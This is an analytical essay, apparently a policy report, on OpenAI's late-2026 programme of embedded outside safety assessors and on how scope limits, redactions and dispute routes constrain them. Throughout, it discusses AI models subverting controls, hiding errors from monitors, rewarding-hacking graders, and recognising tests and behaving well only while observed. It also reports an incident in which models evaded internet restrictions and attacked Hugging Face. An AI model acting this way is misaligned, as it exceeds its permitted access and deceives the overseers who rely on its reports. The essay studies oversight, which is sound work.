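The rules on interviews attracted more suspicion because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved one of the four assessors. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to early coverage, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), an internal investigation had found that the three mishandled information, and some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

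The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak dealt with two outside evaluators over the Hugging Face attack, including METR, which published a detailed report on the attack in late August. Balesni worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI models.

On 8 October the three published an open letter denying the allegations. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two of OpenAI's advisory bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied on X the next day that it had "parted ways" with them after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or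 speaking out".

The researchers give a different account. Chan (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Chan gives no separate explanation for Wang's dismissal.

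Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, that it cited their handling of sensitive information, and that Korbak was a contact for outside evaluators. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule, and about whether OpenAI's real motive was to protect its secrets or to get rid of people who pressed too hard on safety. OpenAI's public statement did not identify the information, the recipient or the policy, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

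The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have had full permission to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI had forbidden him to share. OpenAI could also have enforced a genuine rule more harshly against people whose views it found inconvenient. The researchers want to clear their names, and OpenAI wants to avoid appearing to punish safety work, so neither account should be taken as the full story.

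In the letter, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the researchers also wrote that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate in ways" that had been normal until the week before. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party monitors into the company.

The fear that staff will stop speaking openly is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. The three had already left OpenAI when they described the mood there, and people who are afraid to speak rarely say so publicly. The dismissals could still weaken the assessments, whoever is right about them. About six weeks after the *Journal*'s story, OpenAI announced that METR and Apollo would be working in its offices. An employee whom Apollo now wants to question has heard that Korbak lost his job over the way he talked to METR, even though talking to METR was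 part of that job. The employee doesn't know what Korbak did wrong, if anything, so they can't tell how frank it is safe to be and will probably say less than the rules allow.

OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without discussing anyone's personnel file. It could publish a plain description of what employees may and may not tell an assessor, or at least give one to every employee on the approved-staff list. If the three did violate a clear policy, as OpenAI maintains, the description should be easy to write.

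### Protection from retaliation

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, meaning with a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. Later that month AIWI, a group concerned with whistleblowing in the AI industry, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier AI company. AIWI also disclosed that it had reviewed OpenAI's earlier policy and discussed its findings with the company.

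OpenAI's policy does not clearly protect an employee who talks to an embedded assessor. It allows employees to report concerns to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and protects them if they do so in good faith. It defines outside authorities as regulators, law enforcement, legislatures such as Congress, and other government agencies that enforce laws or can legally receive reports. Apollo, METR and Transluce are none of these. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct.

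An employee on the approved-staff list has permission to talk, so the conversation itself should not count as unauthorised disclosure. But permission to discuss a training run may not cover everything the employee knows about it. Employees who are not on the list have less protection. If they tell Apollo something confidential before OpenAI has agreed to the conversation, the company could treat it as a leak. They can call the California attorney general's hotline about a potentially catastrophic safety issue without notifying OpenAI, so on paper they can raise such a concern more freely with that office, which is suing the company, than with the assessors OpenAI invited in.

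OpenAI also prohibits retaliation for "participating in an investigation", but an employee would have only a weak argument that this covers an interview with Apollo. The investigations that the policy goes on to describe are OpenAI's own, run by departments such as compliance and security. A policy for people who raise concerns is also a poor fit for such interviews, because much of what an assessor needs to hear isn't a concern. An engineer who explains how the grader worked, for example, may not realize that the answer reveals a problem.

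The law may help some employees. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that US federal rules forbid companies from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing, and that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, also contain protections. It is doubtful whether any of these would cover a conversation with a private assessor, so an employee should ask a lawyer first. Employees in the EU may be slightly better off. In an appendix to its policy, OpenAI acknowledges that EU law can protect disclosures to the media or civil society organisations in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

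Employees who want to stay anonymous can use OpenAI's Integrity Line, an internal reporting channel. The compliance team reviews safety concerns that arrive this way and may pass them to the Safety and Security Committee, but the concerns may never reach Apollo. The team aims to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not consider the review a formal investigation.

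OpenAI could close most of this gap by adding embedded assessors to the outside bodies that employees may approach in good faith without telling the company. It would then have to drop the rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI when someone not on the list gets in touch. It could still forbid employees to share secrets unrelated to safety and require the assessors to keep what they hear confidential until OpenAI has reviewed their report.

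## What the assessors may examine, and for how long

Assessors who cannot question staff freely must rely more on models, data and records, and OpenAI decides which of these they see. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work Apollo, Goodfire and METR will do, and Transluce published its own terms.

### The four assignments

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
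| Question | Do models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and could people detect the reasoning? | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour that its tests and monitors may have missed? | How well do OpenAI's own evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
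| Team size | Six people | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Duration | Four months | No figure | Six weeks from early December | No figure |
| Models | Selected released and unreleased models, with training checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from the one run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | No details |
| Data and records | In the first stage: relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | The model's attempts at tasks in training and evaluation; monitoring records | Raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many past transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |
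| Who sets priorities | Apollo wrote the original four claims; OpenAI selects the models | METR, within the run and the agreed access | No details, but OpenAI selects the evaluations | No details, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Outside the scope | In dispute since early December | All other training runs | Evaluations that OpenAI does not select | No details |

METR's assignment has the clearest boundary. OpenAI chose the run, but probably not to make itself look good, since it chose its largest to date. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can come to favour the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning continues, so the largest run is a sensible place to look for problems. METR can also read the model's attempts at tasks alongside the monitoring records, so if it finds an attempt in which the model cheated, it can check whether OpenAI's monitors detected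 it. METR's second assessment would examine the monitoring itself.

Transluce has to judge the quality of OpenAI's evaluations. It can run its own evaluations on the same model to look for deception that OpenAI's missed, and its terms allow it to use some of its own tools for this. It can also read the raw chain of thought of a model that passed, to see whether the model recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. These methods should work for the evaluations that OpenAI shows it.

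Transluce also intends to review the scope of OpenAI's evaluations, which is harder when OpenAI chooses which ones Transluce sees. If it sees only ten, for example, it can report how well those ten work, but it cannot tell whether OpenAI tests for everything it should unless it knows which others exist. A complete list with a one-line description of each evaluation would solve most of this problem while revealing few secrets.

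Apollo largely chose its own questions. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) came out on 1 October, more than six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and contains almost the same four claims. In it, Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely.

OpenAI's version is slightly weaker in two places. Apollo wanted developers to show that subversive reasoning "would be detected", and OpenAI changed this to "detectable". Reasoning can be detectable, in that a person who read it would understand it, even if no person or monitor actually reads it. Apollo also wanted strong tests to suggest that a model has no propensity for subversion, whereas OpenAI's wording requires only that the tests don't bring out such a propensity. Apollo used similar wording to OpenAI's in its own November announcement,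 so it presumably accepted both changes.

OpenAI has more control over Apollo's evidence than over its questions. OpenAI's list for the first of Apollo's two stages covers "selected" models and "relevant" training data, without specifying who decides what is relevant. The list does not mention general records of how OpenAI's staff use models internally, which Apollo needs for its third claim, though these may come in the second stage. It does include behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but Apollo would also need to see unflagged activity to find out what the monitors missed.

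GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how a company monitors the AI agents working inside it, what security controls and permissions restrict those agents, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's programme concentrates on alignment and deals with some of the monitoring, but none of the published descriptions of the four assignments includes an assessment of security controls and permissions. OpenAI may want to leave this area for later, because a description of weak points in the controls would be very useful to an attacker. But this is the area in which the company's safeguards are known to have failed, when its models got round restrictions on internet access in the incident that ended with the Hugging Face attack.

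### How long the assessors have

Apollo's assignment, with six people working full time for four months, comes to roughly 100 person-weeks. This is far larger than the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR's next embedded assessment, with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which the evaluators spent six days at OpenAI.

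GovAI's account of those six days shows how a lack of time and access can weaken an assessment. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Transluce could run into similar trouble. Its six-week pilot includes Christmas and New Year, when many of the people who would handle its requests are likely to be away. If OpenAI takes a week to decide on a request, a sixth of the pilot has gone. Permission granted in the fifth week may be little better than a refusal, because Transluce would hardly have time to use it.

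GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't yet feasible, it would accept periodic reviews of flexible length in the meantime. Once an assessment ends, the team can't check whether the company fixed a problem or whether the next model has the same one. If the dates are fixed, staff also know when outsiders will be looking. This advance notice hardly matters for METR's study of a training run, since the training records already exist, but it could matter for a study of how employees supervise models from day to day.

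A fixed end date does benefit the public in one way, by committing the assessors to produce a report. Permanent assessors could put off publishing to wait for more evidence. GovAI deals with this by recommending detailed public reports at least every three months.

### How an assessor asks for more

OpenAI published its four areas for testing in September, then negotiated a scope with each organisation. It lists "Scoping and iteration" among the programme's protocols, so it apparently expects the scopes to change.

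Transluce describes most clearly how a change would happen. Its staff would ask for the change, OpenAI would decide, and Transluce would publish the outcome and its effect on the conclusions.

Suppose Transluce notices that one of OpenAI's evaluations for reward hacking uses only short coding tasks. It asks for transcripts of longer tasks to see whether the model cheats more when it has more opportunity. If OpenAI agrees, Transluce can check. If OpenAI declines, Transluce can tell readers that it had a reason to doubt the evaluation and was refused the evidence that would settle the doubt.

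Readers would learn nothing about a request that Transluce did not make because it expected a refusal. Transluce should therefore ask for some things it does not expect to get. It should limit the number of these requests, since a long list of hopeless ones would annoy OpenAI and lead readers to ignore refusals.

Transluce's published terms include no deadline for OpenAI's answers and do not require it to give reasons. GovAI recommends that a company grant every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share the reason with the evaluator. At present, an OpenAI manager who wanted to withhold the longer transcripts could reply that they are outside the scope of the pilot, which is true of almost any request for more access. Under GovAI's rule, the manager would have to explain what harm sharing them could do.

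### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo's Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI had treated "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment. EconoTimes reported this on 4 December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's report, which included OpenAI's reply, followed a day later on the technology site Paktechstan. Both outlets are small, but they agree on the central phrase.

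Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going". When Axios asked Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, about Meinke's comments, she said OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety. Her answer defended the company's general record but did not address how much Apollo can see.

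The scope Meinke describes is much narrower than the one OpenAI published in November. OpenAI had promised public and unreleased models, in the plural, along with evaluation results and monitoring systems. It had also announced that Apollo would assess all four claims. If Apollo could see only one part of one model's training, it could do the following:

- For the claim that training did not reward subversion, Apollo could reach a conclusion about that part of that model's training.
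- For the claim that strong tests do not bring out subversion, it could test whatever checkpoints OpenAI supplied from that part. The finished model might behave differently after further training.
- For the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, it could conclude nothing, because records of use are separate from records of training.
- For the claim that people could detect the reasoning behind subversion, it could check whether the model's reasoning was readable at that point. It could not tell whether the reasoning stayed readable later.

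Nightingale, the AI safety group that Von Arx founded, reached a similar judgement in a memo that Faisal quotes. It said OpenAI was offering less access than it had promised in its announcement, and that this access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Von Arx had criticised the programme from the start, so Nightingale is not a new, neutral critic. Faisal also does not explain how Nightingale knew what OpenAI had offered. But Nightingale's conclusion follows if Meinke's description is right, since nobody can use records of part of a model's training to verify how it behaved in use.

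Chen's word "initial" may reconcile the two accounts. OpenAI had said that Apollo would work in two stages, and Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. If the stages match the reports, OpenAI may have offered part of training first and intended to open up the rest later. Meinke would then have been wrong to describe the offer as the full scope.

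This explanation is only partly convincing, because OpenAI's November list of models, evaluation results and monitoring systems was for the first stage. One part of one model's training would also fall well short of that list. OpenAI may have offered more than Meinke's phrase suggests. Chen could have shown this most easily by describing the offer, but did not do so in the remarks that Faisal quotes.

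Apollo stood to gain from complaining, because public pressure might widen its access, and if its reports contain little, readers will already know why. But it also took a risk, because it depends on OpenAI for the rest of this pilot and any later one. Apollo would have been foolish to invent a complaint that OpenAI could refute by publishing its offer. Meinke is therefore probably right that the offer was narrow, though it is less certain that OpenAI regarded the offer as the whole assessment.

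Chen's objection also raises a problem with the announcement. If the two sides were still discussing access in December, OpenAI had announced the assessment before they had settled what Apollo would see. Apollo shares responsibility, since it published its own announcement the same day, though it had been fairly open about its reservations. It called the work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and EconoTimes reports that it had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible one. Even so, OpenAI could name Apollo as an independent assessor from 16 November, while Apollo still did not know whether it could do the assessment OpenAI had described.

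OpenAI has a political reason to settle the dispute. Faisal notes that the company has resisted publicly led oversight of AI, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has pointed to outside organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. Lawmakers will find that argument harder to accept if Apollo says it cannot do the job. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks as of 5 December.

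### What 3,000 clean transcripts would show

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how a narrow scope affects a conclusion. Suppose Apollo randomly selects 3,000 transcripts from one training run, each recording one attempt by the model at a task. Apollo reads them all, never overlooks misbehaviour, and finds none.

This does not prove that the model never misbehaved during the run, since Apollo may have been unlucky in its draw. Let *p* be the true share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour. The chance that one random transcript is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 3,000 are clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or (1 − *p*)^3000. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

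(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001

If the model had misbehaved in more than about 1 in 1,000 transcripts, Apollo would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no misbehavior. It can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the rate in this run was no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of clean transcripts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

That result is useful, but a run with 10 million attempts could still contain up to about 10,000 cases of misbehaviour. Apollo could also miss a rare problem entirely. If a faulty grader had rewarded the model for disabling a logging tool in 1 of every 2,000 attempts, Apollo would have about a 22% chance of drawing 3,000 transcripts without a single example.

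Reading more transcripts lowers the limit only slowly. Apollo would need 30,000 clean transcripts to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Each of its six people would have to read nearly 60 every working day for four months, so Apollo would have to give much of the reading to AI models. That would undermine the assumption of perfect detection. If the readers, human or AI, notice only half of all misbehaviour, the limit from 3,000 apparently clean transcripts doubles to 1 in 500.

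The calculation also depends on Apollo drawing the sample at random from the whole run. If OpenAI supplied the 3,000 transcripts, the result would be only as reliable as OpenAI's method of choosing them. Apollo would need a complete index of the run's transcripts and would have to choose from it without OpenAI's help.

Now suppose that OpenAI opens only the last quarter of the run. The limit of 1 in 1,000 then applies only to that quarter. Apollo's sample could not rule out that the model misbehaved in every transcript from the other three quarters, which would put the rate for the whole run at about 75%. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but the reasons would have to come from outside the sample, and mostly from OpenAI if Apollo cannot look at the rest of the run.

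For the same reason, the sample provides no evidence about training runs from which Apollo drew no transcripts. OpenAI could argue that its other runs probably turned out similarly because they used the same graders and similar tasks. Engineers often reason this way, and the argument may be right, but to check it an assessor would have to look at how the other runs differed, which the narrow scope prevents.

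METR's searches and experiments will presumably target the places where misbehaviour seems most likely, such as tasks on which the model scored suspiciously well. This is a better way to find problems than sampling at random, and a single clear case would show that a problem exists. But a targeted search that finds nothing does not put an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour across the whole run. An assessor with enough time would also sample at random.

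### The case for starting narrow

OpenAI still has good reasons not to open everything at once. Assessors who work on site are likely to come across sensitive information, sometimes by accident, and GovAI recognises that this puts a company's intellectual property at greater risk than remote testing does. It suggests precautions such as supervising the assessors, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work and limiting what they can take away. A company that has never hosted assessors for months at a time may well want to try these precautions on a small amount of material first.

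The security argument supports keeping assessors away from products and research unrelated to their question, but it is a much weaker reason for showing them only part of a model's training. OpenAI has approved all six assessors, and they work on its machines in its offices, so letting them see twenty checkpoints of a model instead of five would add little security risk.

Assessments also take up both sides' time. OpenAI's engineers have to retrieve records and explain them, and may have to put off other work, including safety work. An organisation the size of Transluce presumably can't spare many people for long either. In a short pilot, both sides can discover that a dataset is unusable, or that a request takes ten days to get through the legal department, before they commit to something bigger. Transluce seems to see its six weeks as such a pilot, since it intends to follow up in early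 2027.

A narrow assignment may also produce better work. NPR reported that OpenAI defended the assessment by pointing to the depth of the access, and studying one question in depth can be worth more than a quick look at ten. The best evidence for this is METR's three weeks at Anthropic, when one person examined only some of the company's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

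However, METR only had to find flaws, whereas three of the four claims Apollo has to test are that something did not or does not happen. To support such a claim, an assessor has to check everywhere the thing might have happened, or at least a sample drawn from all those places. A narrow start therefore suits METR's search for misaligned behaviour in one run much better than it suits Apollo's assignment.

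Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An assessor who saw only one part of a model's training could likewise miss a problem that arose in another part.

If OpenAI wants to keep Apollo's access narrow for now, the two could narrow the claims to match. Apollo could examine only whether one stage of one training run rewarded subversion, and state that limit in the title of its first report. The other three claims could wait until OpenAI is ready to provide the evidence for them.

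## What the assessors may publish, and who settles disputes

OpenAI sees an assessor's report before the public does, partly so that it can ask for redactions. It also lists "responsible disclosure periods" among the programme's protocols. The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and allows time for a fix before publishing.

### From draft to published report

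A report is likely to go through these steps:

1. The assessor writes a draft and sends OpenAI an advance copy.
2. OpenAI gets time to fix problems that the draft describes, as it asked for in its September principles.
3. OpenAI requests redactions.
4. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, the assessor can take the dispute to more senior people at OpenAI.
5. The assessor publishes the final text and explains how OpenAI's restrictions affected it.

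Apollo plans two reports, so it will do this twice. Goodfire intends to publish findings as its work progresses, so OpenAI may review them a few at a time.

Transluce doesn't say how long OpenAI's review lasts, and neither does Apollo in the summary of its disclosure terms that Mowshowitz quotes. For comparison, Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, normally gives software makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. If Transluce finished its six weeks in mid-January and then had to wait 90 days, it would publish in mid-April, when OpenAI might already have replaced the models in the report.

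Whether the waiting period has a fixed end matters even more. A company can often patch a software flaw within weeks, but a model that has learned to deceive may need retraining, and nobody can say in advance whether that will work. If publication had to wait until OpenAI considered a problem fixed, the company could delay a report indefinitely without objecting to anything in it.

Delaying publication is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, for instance by showing how to get past a monitor. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a training run rewarded cheating, because an attacker could do little with that information and other companies may be making the same mistake.

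OpenAI used to have much more power over publication. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get the company's written approval before they published anything. OpenAI reviewed their drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. The approval requirement gave the company a veto, whether or not it used that power.

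Transluce now has editorial control over its report, and OpenAI has the right to "request" redactions. Transluce probably has to accept any request that the agreement allows and can contest only the others. Although the word "request" suggests that Transluce can refuse, it also warns that redactions could limit the evidence it can share.

### What OpenAI may remove

Transluce must consider requests to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase covers almost everything an embedded assessor sees, since assessors are embedded to see what is not public. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Three of Transluce's leaders signed the letter in a personal capacity, so Transluce presumably accepted broader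 grounds for redaction than it would have chosen.

Apollo's terms contain a protection that Transluce does not mention. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "simply" weakens this protection, because evidence of a serious problem in training will nearly always be confidential, and OpenAI will rarely have to give embarrassment as its reason. Apollo would have to show that a confidentiality claim was a pretext, which is difficult when the information may really be confidential.

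To see what redaction does to a finding, imagine that Apollo's draft reports a fault in an automatic grader for coding tasks. In 200 of 5,000 sampled attempts, the grader gave full marks to a model that had hidden an error from its monitor. Later checkpoints hid errors four times as often. Readers could end up with any of these versions:

- **The whole draft.** Other researchers can ask how Apollo drew the sample and whether something else changed between the checkpoints. If OpenAI has released the model, they can also test whether it still hides errors.
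- **The numbers without the cause.** OpenAI removes the description of the grader and the tasks. Readers can still judge the size of the problem, but other companies cannot tell whether their own graders have the same fault.
- **The conclusion alone.** Apollo writes that training rewarded some subversion. Readers can check nothing, and have to decide whether they trust Apollo.

Apollo Research had defended the last kind of report before the programme existed. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that an independent third party can review a developer's sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes the developer's safety claims more credible without revealing any secrets. Financial auditors similarly see a company's private accounts and publish a short opinion that investors find useful.

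The comparison with auditors is only partly reassuring. Investors know roughly what an auditor's opinion means because auditors follow shared standards. No such standards exist for deciding whether training rewarded subversion, and Apollo Research acknowledges that it is unclear how to test correctly for scheming even with perfect access. Two honest teams could therefore disagree about the same evidence. Readers who are given only a conclusion must also rely entirely on their trust in the assessor, and OpenAI has already influenced who did the work and what they saw.

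Apollo's paper draws a distinction to decide how much access is safe, but it is also a good way to tell reasonable redactions from excessive ones. Some information, such as training data or chains of thought, is valuable to a rival only in bulk. Other information, such as the details of an algorithm or the source of a company's training data, fits into a few sentences. OpenAI therefore has a strong case for removing a sentence that explains an algorithm, but a weak one for removing a single chain of thought in which a model plans to hide an error. A rival would learn almost nothing from that chain of thought, while readers would learn what the model was doing.

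Apollo's terms do not seem to let OpenAI veto unfavourable conclusions, but they do let it remove the evidence for a finding, and OpenAI could then call the finding unsupported. Apollo's best defence would be to say publicly that OpenAI had removed the evidence, which the terms allow.

### Results about internal-only models

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will draw only on assessments of released ones. Readers can partly check these results by running similar tests on the public versions, though they will not see the models' raw chains of thought.

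For internal-only models, the rule works as a veto that OpenAI obtained in advance. It covers both good and bad results, so OpenAI can't use it to keep only the flattering ones in Transluce's report. But Transluce's published terms do not stop OpenAI from announcing a good result itself.

The ban may end when OpenAI releases the model. In the 2025 contracts, OpenAI defined a non-public model as one it had not released by the tester's proposed publication date. If Transluce's agreement has a similar definition, the ban would not apply to a model released in January when Transluce publishes a report in February. Transluce does not say whether its agreement has such a definition. Either way, the public would learn nothing from Transluce about a model that OpenAI used internally and never released.

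Unreleased models can be dangerous. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists the decisions that OpenAI's employees made during the Hugging Face attack, including how to test "an unreleased model of unknown capability". The models took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face over a weekend. If Transluce had been assessing one of them beforehand under its present terms and had noticed warning signs, it could have told OpenAI about them but could not have published them.

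OpenAI has a reasonable interest in secrecy, because results on an unreleased model could show rivals how far ahead the company is and what it plans to sell next. This is a good reason to withhold a score on a difficult coding test, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often the model deceived its supervisors. A rule that let OpenAI withhold only information about capabilities and product plans would protect most of what it could lose to a competitor.

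The ban could even make an accurate report misleading. If one of OpenAI's evaluations reliably detected deception in its released models but failed on a newer internal model, which recognised the test and behaved well until it was over, Transluce could publish only the first result. Readers would conclude that the evaluation works, although Transluce would know that it fails on the model that matters most.

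### What meta-transparency can tell readers

The assessors respond to such problems mainly by disclosing the restrictions. Apollo Research calls OpenAI's agreement to this disclosure an essential part of the pilot. Apollo can name the questions it could not assess and say when OpenAI declined to provide an attestation. It can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

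Transluce's right to discuss redactions seems a little narrower than Apollo's. It can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, but a redaction may leave a conclusion unchanged while preventing readers from checking it. Transluce could probably address this elsewhere in the report, since it also intends to document the conditions it worked under.

These rights are an improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose terms OpenAI treated as confidential. A tester who followed those contracts strictly would have needed the company's permission even to describe their restrictions.

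But a reader who learns that OpenAI removed some evidence still doesn't know what the evidence showed. Suppose a draft contains 100 pieces of evidence, 20 of which would damage OpenAI. OpenAI removes 16 of those and, because so much of its work is secret, 32 of the 80 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 48 redactions, or one in three, then hide something damaging. A reader who sees a redaction should be somewhat more worried than before, but the most likely explanation is still innocent.

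The result changes if the grounds for redaction are much narrower. OpenAI might then remove only 4 of the harmless pieces. If it still removed the 16 damaging ones, 80% of the redactions would hide something damaging, and readers could reasonably treat each one as a warning. That would give OpenAI a good reason to redact less. Meta-transparency therefore works best when the grounds for redaction are narrow, but Transluce's are broad.

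Meta-transparency is also hard to reconcile with the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. In the case of the evaluation that fails on a newer model, Transluce might want to write that the ban had seriously affected its conclusions. An alert reader would guess that the internal model had done badly, and OpenAI could object that Transluce had in effect published the result. If Transluce instead included a standard sentence regardless of its findings, it would respect the ban, but readers would learn nothing. The agreement would work better if it explicitly allowed Transluce to warn readers when its public findings do not hold for the internal models it tested.

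A warning is also less useful to decision-makers. A lawmaker who reads that Apollo could not fully assess whether training rewarded subversion learns that OpenAI's claim remains unproven. This is better than false reassurance, but the lawmaker still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

### The route for disputes

Transluce must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI. The dispute can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's protocols for the whole programme include a section on dispute resolution, so the other assessors probably have a similar route.

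The first two stages help resolve misunderstandings. For example, an executive may quickly see that a cautious lawyer has removed something harmless. But neither the contact nor the executives are neutral about a finding that embarrasses OpenAI, so the committee is the only stage with any claim to independence.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as one of its members, and reorganised it without him that September. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The membership may have changed since then.

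The committee can require safety measures and can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI committed to this arrangement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Not For Private Gain describes safety and security as the one narrow area in which the nonprofit kept total control over the company. The campaign opposed much of the restructuring and has no reason to exaggerate what the nonprofit kept, which gives its description some credibility.

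The committee's power over a disputed redaction is less clear. Transluce calls it an oversight committee and says that disputes can reach it, but does not say that its decisions bind OpenAI's managers or that it must answer by a deadline. The committee could probably order OpenAI to withdraw a redaction if it considered the matter one of safety, but OpenAI's managers could reply that the wording of a report concerns trade secrets and is theirs to decide.

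Transluce calls the committee independent. It is fairly independent of OpenAI's management, since Altman no longer sits on it. The Foundation's directors also have to put its mission ahead of investors' returns when they deal with safety. But the committee is less independent of OpenAI as an institution:

- At the time of the restructuring, Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board, with the right to observe meetings of the company's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both boards, so they also helped to direct the company whose redactions they might have to judge.
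- The Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring. A report that frightened customers or investors could make the Foundation poorer.
- The committee already oversees OpenAI's safety work. If Transluce finds that the company's evaluations have been missing deception for a year, readers may ask why the committee did not notice.

The most serious of these problems is probably that the committee is itself responsible for safety, so an assessor's findings could embarrass even members with no financial interest. Someone with no responsibility for OpenAI's safety, agreed on by both sides beforehand, would be a better judge of disputes over redactions. For example, a retired judge with security clearance and a technical adviser could read a disputed page and decide within a few days whether publishing it would do real harm.

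The committee is better suited to acting on findings that the public cannot see. It will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, presumably including the results for internal-only models. If Transluce found that an evaluation failed on an unreleased model, the committee could order better tests or stop the release, even if OpenAI's managers redacted that finding from the public report.

This partly addresses Apollo Research's earlier concern that embedded evaluations would achieve little if companies gave the findings little weight in their decisions. But the committee has no known duty to respond to Transluce's findings or to disclose what it did about them. A short public statement that it had read the report and made, say, three demands of management would show outsiders that the findings had some effect, without revealing anything secret.

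### Leaving the programme

Transluce does not mention a right to withdraw in its published terms, and Apollo does not mention one in the summary that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI could hardly force either to continue. Transluce would lose no fee by leaving, but it would probably lose the planned follow-up assessment.

An assessor that left could probably explain some of its reasons in public. Apollo has the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, so it should be able to say so if OpenAI refused it the evidence it needed. Apollo complained publicly about its scope in December, which suggests that it does not have to wait for a final report to say such things. Saying that it had left because of something it saw a model do would be much riskier, because the observation could be confidential.

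Transluce's position is less certain. It promises to report on requests, refusals and working conditions, but mostly in a final report, which it might never write if it withdrew partway through. The agreement should make clear that an assessor may still discuss these matters after withdrawing. Otherwise OpenAI could argue that an assessor who withdraws has given up the right to explain why.

Publicly traded American companies face a stricter rule when their financial auditor resigns. The company must announce the resignation within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting. It must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and file that letter publicly. Investors therefore learn of a serious dispute even if both sides would have preferred to keep it private.

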